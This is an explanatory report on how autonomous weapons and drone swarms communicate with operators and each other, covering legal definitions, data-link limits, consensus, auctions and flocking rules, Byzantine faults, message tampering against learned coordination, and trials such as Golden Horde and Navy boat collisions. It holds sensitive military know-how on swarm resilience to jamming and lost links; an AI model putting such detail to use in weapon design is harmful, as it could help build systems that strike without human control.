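# Communication and coordination among autonomous weapons and with their operators: the risks they create

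## What do autonomous weapons communicate, and with whom?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Some work alone. A naval mine, for example, lies on the seabed until a ship's noise or magnetic field sets it off, and it exchanges no messages. Others depend on communication, such as attack drones that report to an operator, divide a search area among themselves, or take a target's position from a radar many kilometres away. These links let a group of machines do what no single machine could. They also create risks, because messages can be late, wrong or lost, and because machines can respond to one another faster than people can follow, with results that no one ordered.

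### What counts as one weapon

The definition above is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and attacks if they match. Whoever switched the weapon on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. This process does not require artificial intelligence. The automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship can work this way, and so can certain loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle until they find a target. The ICRC's definition excludes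 weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked, as well as software that only advises human decision-makers.

According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. This supervision requires a communication link, which is easy to maintain when the operator sits a few decks below a ship's gun and much harder when the weapon is a drone far behind enemy lines.

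It is less obvious what counts as a single weapon. Suppose a small drone with a camera and no warhead spots a vehicle, a computer in a truck classifies the vehicle as a tank, and a missile launched from somewhere else flies to it, without a person stepping in. Together the three machines have identified, selected and attacked a target, though none did all of this by itself. States have argued over this point under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The experts dropped that phrase in September 2026, and their final report refers instead to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological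 components operating together". According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the report.

Delegations welcomed the change for reasons that are hard to reconcile. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate on 1 September, Israel's delegate found the old phrase ambiguous and potentially too broad, while South Africa's liked the new one because it covers functions that a weapon performs as part of a wider set of systems. The Chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this. Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery would not count as part of the weapon, since the battery can fire without it. Machines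 can "operate together" far more loosely. In a network, the sensor that finds the target, the computer that confirms it and the launcher that fires may differ each time. On this reading, an autonomous weapon has no fixed boundary, and it is not always possible to list its parts in advance.

Sari's reading seems better, at least for networks. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the Chair also said that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers built it for. However, the Chair called the text a working characterisation, and it binds no one. In November 2026 states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not agree to negotiate a treaty, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

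### Three kinds of exchange

If a commander sends ten armed drones into a valley to find and destroy a mobile radar, the drones send messages to three kinds of recipients.

One party that autonomous weapons communicate with is the operator, who sends orders telling the drones where to search, what to attack and when to stop. Depending on how the commander has set up the mission, the operator may also send permission to fire or a recall. Each drone sends back status reports with its position, its remaining battery, what its camera shows and whether it has attacked. In *Swarm Robotics*, Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli (2020), of the UN's disarmament research institute, stress the need for communication in both directions. They use "command" to mean deciding, and "control" to mean carrying out the decision, watching the outcome and reporting it to whoever decides next. An operator needs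 the reports to know what the drones are doing and a working outbound link to change it.

The permission message also helps determine whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon. If the drone must wait for a person to approve its particular target, it is not acting as one. If the operator changes a setting so that silence counts as approval, or so that no approval is needed, the same drone on the same flight becomes an autonomous weapon. Much of what happens in practice falls between these cases. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and intervenes when needed while the machine handles the details.

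The drones also send messages to each other. They broadcast their positions so that they keep apart and do not search the same slope twice. They share detections, each perhaps a location, a time and a figure for how confident the software is that the object is a radar. They also send task claims, which tell the other drones to leave a target alone because one drone is taking it. Two drones may dive on the same radar if a claim gets lost, and possibly none will if the drone that claimed it crashes. Task allocation, the process of deciding which drone does what, depends on these messages. Humans read very few of them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of each unit in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive, so a person has to influence the group as a whole.

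Autonomous weapons may also communicate with the wider military network of radars, aircraft, ships and command posts. This network shares information as tracks. A track is a system's running record of one detected object, with its position, motion and presumed identity. A missile battery may act on a track that a distant radar created and several computers have since updated. The identity can come from identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question and answer by which a system recognises friendly aircraft. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of an answer is poor evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft with a broken or wrongly set transponder doesn't answer either.

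Sharing tracks gives every participant more information, but it also spreads mistakes. If one station labels an airliner's track "hostile", every weapon that relies on the shared picture receives that label, usually without the raw measurements that might have cast doubt on it. People pass on judgements similarly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe military decision-making as a division of labour in which an analyst who proposes one target and sets others aside has already narrowed the commander's choices.

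### What the links can carry

A data link is a radio or other channel that carries data between weapons, sensors and operators. Three of its properties come up repeatedly.

Bandwidth is the amount of data the channel can carry each second. A position report needs a few hundred bits, while usable video needs a million or more per second, so a link that can carry one drone's video could instead carry thousands of position reports. If every machine in a group communicates directly with every other, n machines form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten drones and 4,950 for a hundred. This is one reason designers of large groups let each machine communicate only with its neighbours, or have machines send short summaries instead of pictures.

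Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. Over a few kilometres of direct radio, the travel time is negligible. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach it and come back down, and an order plus its acknowledgement takes about half a second. In that time, a drone at 100 kilometres per hour covers some 13 metres and a missile at the speed of sound covers about 160. Processing, relays and especially the operator's own thinking add to the delay. The operator always sees the situation as it was a moment earlier, and for fast weapons that delay can be decisive.

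Jamming drowns a signal in noise on the same frequency, and its success depends largely on distance. In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's noise reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. But a signal of the same power from another drone 100 metres away arrives 100 times stronger than the noise. Real antennas, terrain and frequency-hopping radios change these figures a great deal, but the long link to the operator still tends to fail before the short links between the machines. An enemy may also send false signals instead of noise (spoofing), which is worse in one respect because there is no gap in the traffic to reveal the attack.

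Links also fail without enemy interference. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention ordinary interruptions and note that communication with underwater systems may not be possible at all. Seawater absorbs radio waves, and sound, the usual substitute, takes about two thirds of a second to travel one kilometre.

### Four ways of organising a swarm

A swarm is a group of machines that communicate or respond to one another and act together towards a common goal. A hundred drones that each fly a separate programmed route to a separate destination are a large salvo, not a swarm. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) suggests the term "proto-swarm" for mass attacks of this kind. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since it may carry only cameras, or a person may approve each strike. Engineers call the individual machines in a swarm or network "nodes", and a swarm's nodes may even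 include a piloted aircraft.

Verbruggen distinguishes four ways of organising a swarm. Under central control, a single leader collects reports from every drone and assigns each a task. For example, one drone or a computer on the ground could hold the whole map and send the other drones to their sectors. Under hierarchical coordination, the leader instructs a few squad leaders, each of which directs its own drones. In coordination by consensus, the drones decide among themselves without a leader, for instance by voting or by holding an auction in which the drone that can reach a radar most easily wins the job. In emergent coordination, each drone follows simple rules about the drones around it, such as keeping a set distance, turning when they turn and moving towards unsearched ground. An orderly search arises from these many adjustments without a leader or a vote, much as a flock of birds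 turns together.

The gains and losses differ mainly between the two arrangements with a leader and the two without. A central planner has all the information in one place, so it finds a good-enough plan quickly, and people can more easily work out in advance what the group will do. But the computation is heavy, commands take time to reach everyone, and losing the leader can cripple the group. Layers presumably reduce this last weakness, since losing one squad leader need not disable the other squads. Leaderless swarms have no single point of failure, need less bandwidth and are easy to enlarge. They can also produce complex results from simple machines, sometimes including solutions their designers had not thought of. However, each node acts on local information, so a drone at the north end of the valley may respond sensibly to its three neighbours while no person or machine has a view of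 the whole. Verbruggen concludes that decentralised swarms resist disrupted communications best but are less predictable than centralised ones.

She drew this comparison from research on swarm robotics when most swarms existed only in simulations and laboratories, so it describes design tendencies rather than performance in combat. Many roboticists would also object to calling the centralised kinds "swarms".

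### Why militaries want it

Cheap machines that work together appeal to armed forces partly because they could restore lost numbers. Verbruggen points out that European forces spent decades buying better weapons in smaller numbers, until unit costs rose so far that most could afford only a few. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a swarm that converges on a missile site and overwhelms its launchers by sheer quantity. Without coordination, that quantity could be wasted, because the drones may all chase the same decoy.

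Drones also message each other directly because it is faster. When one drone detects a radar and a second is better placed to hit it, a direct message between them takes a fraction of a second, while reporting to an operator and waiting for a decision and an order takes many seconds or longer. That delay may lose the only chance to hit a radar that switches off and drives away.

The third attraction is resistance to damage and jamming. If one node fails, another takes over its task, and a group that coordinates internally needs its operator less often. This independence is also a danger, because a recall order travels over the same link as every other order. If a swarm keeps attacking after the enemy has cut that link, its own commander can't call it off. Low cost also creates risk. Verbruggen notes that simple, inexpensive nodes have poorer sensors, radios and processors, the parts on which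 correct identification and reliable messages depend.

This communication raises three concerns. The first is reliability, or whether messages arrive in time and are true, and whether the group still does its job when some are late, missing or false. The second is predictability, or whether anyone can foresee what the group will do. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess beforehand the lawfulness of every strike an autonomous weapon might carry out, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out the group's behaviour from the rules of individual machines. The third is command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his or her control. It is harder to apply when the decisive message passed between two machines, because it assumes that someone had control and knew, or should have known, what was happening.

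## How do weapons divide tasks among themselves?

Ten drones searching a valley for a radar must agree on where it is, decide which of them will attack it, and avoid colliding. Engineers usually solve these problems separately, using averaging procedures (known as consensus) to agree on quantities such as a position or an arrival time, auctions to assign targets, and simple rules about neighbouring machines to control spacing and movement. A swarm may use all three methods at once, and bad messages disrupt each in a different way.

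### Consensus

Suppose drones A, B and C have each estimated how far along the valley road the radar stands. A and B put it at 10 kilometres and C at 13. A can exchange messages with B, and B with C, but A and C are out of each other's range. In every round, each drone moves its estimate part of the way towards its neighbours' estimates:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε · Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is drone i's estimate, the sum runs over the neighbours j whose messages reach it, and ε is a step size the designer picks. With ε = 1/3, the estimates go from 10, 10 and 13 to 10, 11 and 12 after one round, and to about 10.3, 11 and 11.7 after two. They converge on 11, the average of the starting values, although A receives no messages directly from C.

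The estimates converge to the average if the links are fixed and two-way, a chain of links joins every pair of drones, and ε is positive and smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has. If links come and go, the drones still reach agreement as long as, within every period of some fixed length, the links that worked at least once connect the whole group.

Agreement on the correct average is easier to disrupt. If C's first message to B gets lost while B's message to C arrives, C moves to 12 and B stays at 10. The three estimates now add up to 32 instead of 33, and no later message restores the missing kilometre. The drones will still agree, but on 10.67 kilometres, over 300 metres below the true average of 11. Late messages also shift the result, because each drone moves towards estimates that its neighbours have since changed. In designs that compare a neighbour's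 old estimate with the drone's own estimate from the same moment, a long enough delay makes the corrections overshoot, and the estimates swing further and further apart.

If a message is duplicated, the receiver may count one neighbour twice, but serial numbers easily prevent this. A single report that arrives by two routes and looks like two reports is harder to catch. Suppose drone A starts from even odds that an object is a radar, and its camera detection raises its confidence to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A second, independent detection of the same quality would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if drone C receives A's detection both directly and through drone B, and treats the relayed copy as B's own detection, C will reach 94% on the evidence of one camera. A weapon set to attack above 90% would then attack an object that had been identified with only 80% confidence.

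### Auctions

Suppose munition A scores target 1 at 9 and target 2 at 5, while munition B scores them at 8 and 6. The scores might combine distance, remaining fuel and the value of the target. A central planner with all four scores would send A to target 1 and B to target 2, because that pairing totals 15 (9 + 6) and the reverse totals 13 (5 + 8).

An auction can reach the same plan without a planner. Each munition keeps a table of the highest bid it knows of for each target. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, describe a standard version, which works as follows here:

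1. Each munition selects its best target among those where its score beats the bid in its table. The tables start empty, so both select target 1. A records a bid of 9 and B a bid of 8.
2. Both broadcast their new entries.
3. A receives the 8, which is lower than its own bid, and keeps target 1. B receives the 9, enters it in its table and gives up target 1.
4. B bids again. It cannot beat 9 on target 1, so it bids 6 on target 2. A receives this bid, which beats its own score of 5, and leaves target 2 to B.

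In larger groups, each machine also passes on the bids it receives. This lets the whole group agree even when many members have no direct link to each other, according to *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (2024). The resulting plan is not always the best one. If A scored the two targets at 9 and 8 and B scored them at 8 and 1, the same steps would give A the first target and B the second, for a total of 10, although the opposite pairing is worth 16.

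If the radio loses the bids, both munitions attack target 1 and neither attacks target 2. The total is then at most 9, assuming that a second hit adds nothing. The outcome here depends on whether B receives A's bid. If it does, B switches to target 2 whether or not A receives anything. If it doesn't, B's table still shows B as the winner. Sending the bid more than once helps. When half of all messages fail independently, the chance of losing all three copies of a bid is 12.5%. But hills and jammers cause losses in bursts, so the copies are often lost together. A bid that arrives after B has begun its final dive is as bad as a lost one. Duplicates do little harm, because the highest of 9, 9 and 8 is still 9, but without timestamps an old copy can revive a claim that its owner has since dropped.

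Lott and Honary measured the effect of message loss with more machines and more targets. In each of 100 layouts, four simulated robots on a grid had to divide ten targets among themselves before setting off. A plan was complete if every target appeared in exactly one robot's route, and stable if it then stayed the same through repeated checks.

| How the robots settle the plan | Stable plans, no loss | Complete plans, 50% loss | Stable plans, 50% loss |
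|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of ordered target lists | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Negotiation over each target's effect on route length | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Exchange of whole team plans | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Prediction of teammates' choices, then exchange | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Identical calculation on every robot, no messages | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two methods that survived rely on calculation rather than messages. The identical calculation gave identical answers only because all four robots started with the same list of targets and positions. Drones that have each seen a different part of a battlefield do not share such a list. In separate runs, the robots moved and learned by radio which targets their teammates had already visited. Under degraded communication, identical calculation led to about 1.7 redundant visits per ten-target mission. Exchanging whole plans led to about 1.35, one of the two lowest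 figures, even though it had almost never produced a stable plan in advance. For a weapon, a redundant visit means a second strike on a place already hit, where people may have gathered since.

Poor communication also changes which settings work best. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), the same researchers varied how many targets each robot could claim ahead of time, in 10,800 runs. With perfect communication, total travel was lowest when robots could claim up to 12 targets, in effect no limit. With 25% of messages lost, the best limit fell to 2 for two of the three methods. For those two, keeping the limit at 12 increased total travel by 14.4% and 7.2% and lengthened the longest single route by 30% and 42%. A swarm tuned on a test range with reliable communication may therefore have the wrong settings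 for a battlefield, even if its software works as designed.

When enemy fire destroys a munition, it sends no notice, so its claim on a task stays in the other machines' tables. One remedy is to let claims expire unless their owner keeps renewing them. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, tested this on simulated drones that had to take up positions that formed a picture, as in a light show. At the harshest of four difficulty levels, an auction with permanent claims succeeded in 5% of runs, because a single wrong claim blocked a position permanently. Two tuned methods with expiring claims succeeded in 98% and 99%.

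A shorter expiry time would let survivors replace lost drones sooner, but it would also treat more working drones as dead when their messages failed to arrive. After half the drones had silently disappeared, the survivors under Horaira's own method took a median of 186 time steps to restore most of the picture, compared with 27 for a central planner with perfect information. A survivor had to wait about 79 steps for the old claim to fade before it could take over a vacated position. With very short radio range and 80% of messages lost, the ranking reversed, with permanent claims succeeding in 97% of runs and the two expiring methods in 77% and 7%. If the expiry time in an armed swarm is too short, a second munition goes after a target while the first is still on its way.

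### Local rules

The best-known local rules come from Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher who simulated flocks of birds in 1987. Many times a second, each machine computes three small changes to its velocity. Separation pushes it away from neighbours that are too close, alignment turns it towards their average direction and speed, and cohesion pulls it towards their average position. The machine adds up these changes, using weights the designer has chosen, and adjusts its velocity by the total. For a search, the designer adds a fourth change that pulls the machine towards unsearched ground.

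Rules of this kind can also divide targets, though less reliably. Suppose each munition heads for its highest-scoring target unless a neighbour is already on course for it. If munition A turns towards target 1 first, munition B detects this and takes target 2. If both turn towards target 1 at the same time, both may give way, detect that it is free again and turn back. No table records which munition has which target, so neither the munitions nor their operator can look it up.

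With emergent coordination, a drone can often measure its neighbours' positions with its own camera or radar, in which case jamming the radio has no effect. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe emergent coordination as an option for swarms whose members cannot communicate explicitly. Where drones do send their positions by radio, a lost message can leave a drone unaware of a neighbour, and a late one gives a position the neighbour has already left. Duplicate messages are harmless if the newest position replaces the previous one.

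Horaira's simulations show the value of preventing collisions without relying on messages. A separate filter on each drone used only the neighbours' measured positions and blocked any move that might lead to a collision, whatever the allocation software had decided. All 720 test runs ended in collisions without the filter and none did with it, though forming the picture took 14 to 23% longer. Across all the experiments, drones using Horaira's method still overlapped slightly in 5 of 21,088 runs, mostly in dense traffic jams.

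### When the group splits

A ridge or a jammer can split a swarm into groups that cannot communicate with each other. Under consensus, A and B would then settle on 10 kilometres while C stayed at 13, and no message within either group would reveal the disagreement. In an auction, each group assigns one of its own weapons to the same target. Under flocking rules, the groups form two orderly flocks that may search the same ground.

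Swarms with a leader have a similar problem. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe succession rules, under which leadership passes to another drone, such as the one with the lowest tail number, when the leader fails. This works if the leader has crashed, but if it is only out of range, the swarm has two leaders, and both may assign the same targets.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, measured how gaps in communication affected a simulated rescue mission in which 10 drones had to reach 30 sites before their deadlines. When all the drones could communicate with each other, a standard auction completed 82% of the tasks. With a radio range of 250 metres, it completed 59%, because the drones tried to agree before take-off and most of their messages reached nobody. The method that completed the most tasks with full communication (90%) completed the fewest without it (25%), because it relied most heavily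 on complete information.

Letting the drones bid throughout the flight raised the auction's result to 71%, but tasks were reassigned 660 times in the median run. The auction inflates this count by releasing whole lists of tasks. Liu and Zhang's method reached 79% with about 19 reassignments. It discourages drones from bidding on distant tasks, sets aside neglected tasks near their deadline for any drone that can reach them, and locks a drone's current task once the drone is working on it or close to arrival. Adding the lock alone roughly halved the number of messages per completed task. On a weapon, such a lock would have to block rival bids but not an order to abort.

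Better software can reduce these losses, but it cannot remove the choice A faces when it receives nothing from B. A can attack and risk duplicating B's strike, or wait and risk that neither attacks. Requiring an acknowledgement does not solve this. If A attacks only after B confirms, B cannot know whether its confirmation arrived, so B would need a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no exchange over an unreliable link can guarantee that both sides act together. Rescuers may prefer a duplicated visit to a missed one. For weapons, the choice between attacking and waiting also affects anyone near the target, so it should not be left to a software default.

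### False messages

Besides arriving late or not at all, messages can be false because of a faulty sensor, a software error or an enemy. False messages easily cause errors in the simplest versions of all three methods. Under consensus, a single node that keeps broadcasting the same wrong value eventually pulls every other node's estimate to that value. In an auction, a false bid of 100 on target 1 makes every munition leave that target alone. False position reports can push a flock off course.

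Each weakness has a partial remedy. Nodes can discard the highest and lowest values before averaging, which keeps a limited number of faulty nodes from corrupting the result if the network has enough links. Munitions can check whether bids are plausible, since a drone 20 kilometres away should not be able to outbid one above the target. Drones can also give their own sensors priority over reported positions.

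The hardest fault to handle is a node that sends different messages to different recipients. Computer scientists call such faults "Byzantine", after a thought experiment about treacherous generals. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group using unsigned messages can guarantee agreement despite f faulty nodes only if it has at least 3f + 1 nodes in total.

In a group of three drones, one faulty drone can cause the other two to act differently. Suppose drone A inspects a vehicle and sends "strike" or "hold" to drones B and C, which then compare what they received. B receives "strike" from A, but C reports that A sent "hold". Either C is faulty, in which case B should follow A and strike, or A is faulty and sent C the opposite order. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. Because it must follow A when C is faulty,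 it also follows A when A is faulty. By the same reasoning, C follows A too. If A is the faulty drone, B therefore strikes while C holds.

A fourth drone, D, breaks the tie. If C is faulty and A sends "strike" to everyone, B receives "strike" from A and D and a false "hold" from C, so the majority gives B the correct order. If A is faulty and sends "strike" to B and D but "hold" to C, the other three relay these orders to each other accurately. Each then has two strikes and one hold, so they agree. Tolerating two faulty drones takes seven in total, and tolerating ten takes 31. These totals assume that every drone can reach every other directly. In a sparser network, tolerating f faulty drones also requires at least 2f + 1 separate routes between each pair, which a swarm that communicates only with near neighbours may not have.

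Digital signatures let three drones tolerate one faulty member, and in principle let a group tolerate any number. If A signs its orders, C cannot invent a "hold" from A, because C cannot produce A's signature. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C can show each other both, conclude that A is faulty and hold fire by default. These results hold only if messages arrive within a known time. When delays have no known limit, as under jamming, a group again needs 3f + 1 drones to tolerate f faulty ones, even with signatures.

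Authentication protects well against outsiders who forge messages, and serial numbers or timestamps stop them from replaying old ones. It protects less well against a captured drone that still holds valid keys. If the whole swarm shares one key, authentication shows only that some member sent a message, so a single captured drone can impersonate any of the others. Drones can also agree on a wrong judgement. If all the drones run the same recognition software, they may all mistake the same bus for a radar launcher, so a unanimous vote is little more reliable than a single drone's classification.

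### Learned coordination

Designers wrote the methods above by hand. A newer approach trains machines together by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score. The machines learn what to send each other as well as how to act. Their messages are often strings of numbers that a person cannot interpret, so neither an operator nor the receiving machine can easily tell a false message from a true one.

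Teams that learn to coordinate can rely heavily on communication, and their performance while communication works may not reveal this. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, trained teams of two to four agents on five simulated tasks, then cut off a growing share of their messages while a prediction model filled in the missing ones. With a standard model, performance on three tasks dropped sharply once fewer than 40% of messages arrived, but it barely changed on the other two, even with no communication.

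The researchers then trained the model to focus on the moments that mattered most for the team's success. In one task, one agent could see the target but not its own position, while its partner could see positions but not the target. With full communication, the average score was about −24 (scores closer to zero are better). With no communication, it fell to −103 with the standard model and −38 with the improved one.

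*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of three to eight agents in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit against the game's own army. The researchers trained the teams with perfect communication, then removed 90% of the messages and ran 1,000 battles per method in each of five scenarios. On average, teams that skipped the missing messages kept 60.1% of their original win rate, while teams with an added module that predicted those messages kept 92.1%.

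When a new message doesn't arrive, reusing the last one could be worse than having none. In a battle of five units against six, teams won 39.3% of the time with full communication, 2.5% with none and 0.5% with old messages reused. An old message gives a teammate's past position, and a team trained on fresh messages has not learned to discount it. The prediction module raised the win rate to 30.1%, but the team still lost almost a quarter of the battles it would have won with full communication.

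*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) found that an attacker can harm a whole team of agents trained to work together by changing some of the messages to just one of them. The study assumed an attacker who knows the system completely and can intercept and change its traffic, a worst case that encryption and authentication are meant to prevent. Defences can also protect the radio link itself. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) trained swarm members to choose their channels and transmission power together against a jammer that reacts to them. In simulation, the swarm came close to the best result possible with perfect information.

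Hu and colleagues also tested a filter that compares each incoming message with the team's expected behaviour and with messages from other teammates. They tested it against random alterations, replays of old messages and alterations tailored to the receiver's internal state, with 90% of genuine messages still missing. Tailored alterations did the most damage and replays the least. The filter restored performance, even when tampering was more frequent than in training and when the attacker controlled whole agents. However, the researchers trained a separate filter for each kind of tampering and tested it only against that kind, whereas a real enemy would not reveal in advance which kind it planned to use.

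## What have trials and combat use found?

The figures on message loss so far come from simulations, which researchers can repeat thousands of times. There is much less evidence from real weapons. It consists mainly of a few American test programmes and reports from the war in Ukraine, and most of it comes from the armed forces that ran the tests or the companies that sell the software. Official test reports tend to give the date, number of machines and result for each flight, while companies often give totals that outsiders cannot check.

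### Bombs that share out targets

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme aimed to make bombs cooperate after an aircraft had released them. Engineers fitted the Small Diameter Bomb, a satellite-guided glide bomb, with a radio, a processor with coordination software and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the radios formed a mesh network, in which devices extend the signal's range by relaying it to one another.

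Mission planners tightly limited what the bombs could do on their own. They loaded the bombs with rules of engagement, which restricted their targets, and an approved list of "plays". A play is a fixed group behaviour, such as hitting several targets at the same moment, that the bombs start when preset conditions are met.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* describes the first test, on 15 December 2020. An F-16 released two bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The preloaded rules ranked two other targets above the jammer, so the software chose those. But the bombs carried the wrong software load, and the guidance commands for those targets never reached the navigation system. Both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

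Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, called this "only partial success" and wrote that the bombs could not pass targeting updates to each other. The laboratory gave a more specific account, in which the fault lay inside the weapons, between the coordination software and the navigation system. If that is right, monitoring the radio traffic would not have revealed the problem, because the bombs exchanged messages and agreed on a sensible plan before flying somewhere else. The fail-safe worked on a test range, where planners can keep the default location empty. In a war, someone would have to be sure that the location was still safe to hit when the bomb arrived.

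The team corrected the software, checked it in simulations that included the real hardware, and dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) reports that the bombs detected a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times, with no person intervening.

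The laboratory describes the bombs as semi-autonomous because they follow preloaded rules and use only approved plays. That label fits if a planner had already picked the particular targets and the bombs only divided them among themselves. It fits the February flight less well. If the planner had specified only a type of target, and the bombs found an example of it after release, they were acting as autonomous weapons.

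In the final Golden Horde test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021), a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in mid-flight. Two bombs also hit a single location at the same time, and two others made a synchronised attack on separate targets. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* confirms that the weapons accepted the update and guided themselves to their targets. This is evidence that people can redirect a group of weapons after release. But a group that accepts new targets from outside must also reject forged ones, and the test's three objectives did not include this.

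According to the Air Force, all ten bombs in the last two tests worked as they should, but ten is a small sample. Even if each bomb had a one-in-four chance of failing, ten independent drops would all succeed about 6% of the time. These drops were not independent, because bombs that fly together share software and a radio network, so a single fault can affect them all, as it did in December.

The Air Force had also planned to fly cooperating decoys, and then decoys and bombs together. It cancelled both flights and moved the Golden Horde programme to the Colosseum, a simulation environment that pairs real weapons with virtual copies. The programme therefore never tested in flight whether different types of weapon could cooperate.

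### Drones under jamming

The GPS jammer in the first Golden Horde test interfered with the bombs' navigation but not with the radio link between them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on the problem of interference with radio links in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). Around 2018 and 2019, small propeller-driven Tigershark drones flew at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, together with simulated drones, against simulated targets and defences. The drones shared what they had detected and planned their tasks jointly, using little bandwidth, while one mission commander supervised the group.

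According to DARPA, the drones kept following the commander's last instructions when communications became poor or failed. The agency wanted this result, which is more relevant to combat than a flight with perfect radio contact. However, the drones would also have kept following those instructions if the commander had changed plans during the outage. The targets were simulated, so the flights could not show whether the group would have recognised a real air-defence vehicle, or how the other drones would have responded if one had misidentified a target.

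### Collisions at sea

The US Navy wants fleets of small unmanned boats that can move in swarms without human command. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published in Dawn, describes two accidents in the summer of 2025 that involved much simpler tasks.

In July, during a test of several unmanned boats off California, one stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix its software, a second boat struck its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stationary boat by its appearance as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

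The earlier accident happened on 23 June, when a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel. The vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was unhurt. According to The Maritime Executive, the vessel accelerated because someone had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were caused by a mix of human error and software failure, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external software that directed them. The two explanations of the towing accident can both be true, since a person may have sent the wrong command and the software may have passed it to a boat that should have ignored it while under tow. As a simple safeguard, the boat could refuse engine commands until someone confirms that the tow line is off.

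The cause of the collision is less clear. The stationary boat may have stopped reporting its position, the moving boat may have received the report and not acted on it, or the two may never have exchanged positions. In any case, a boat at sea needs to detect obstacles with its own sensors, as Horaira's simulated drones did, because many obstacles have no radio. Human supervision was also a poor safeguard. At 30 knots a boat covers about 15 metres a second, so an official busy with a fault on one boat has perhaps 20 seconds to notice that another, 300 metres away, is heading for it.

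After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris defended the software's safety, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. By then, BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs.

### Drone groups in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have used coordinated groups of drones since about 2024, and the best-documented software comes from Swarmer, a company founded by Ukrainians. OODA Loop's *The Robots Are Coming* (2024) describes a demonstration in which five Swarmer engineers took about 20 minutes to prepare three reconnaissance drones and two bombers. Yaroslav Sherstyuk, a former Ukrainian army officer, marked two targets on a map and pressed start, and the first reconnaissance drones computed their own routes. Because a person had supplied the locations,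 the demonstration tested the drones' coordination more than their ability to recognize targets.

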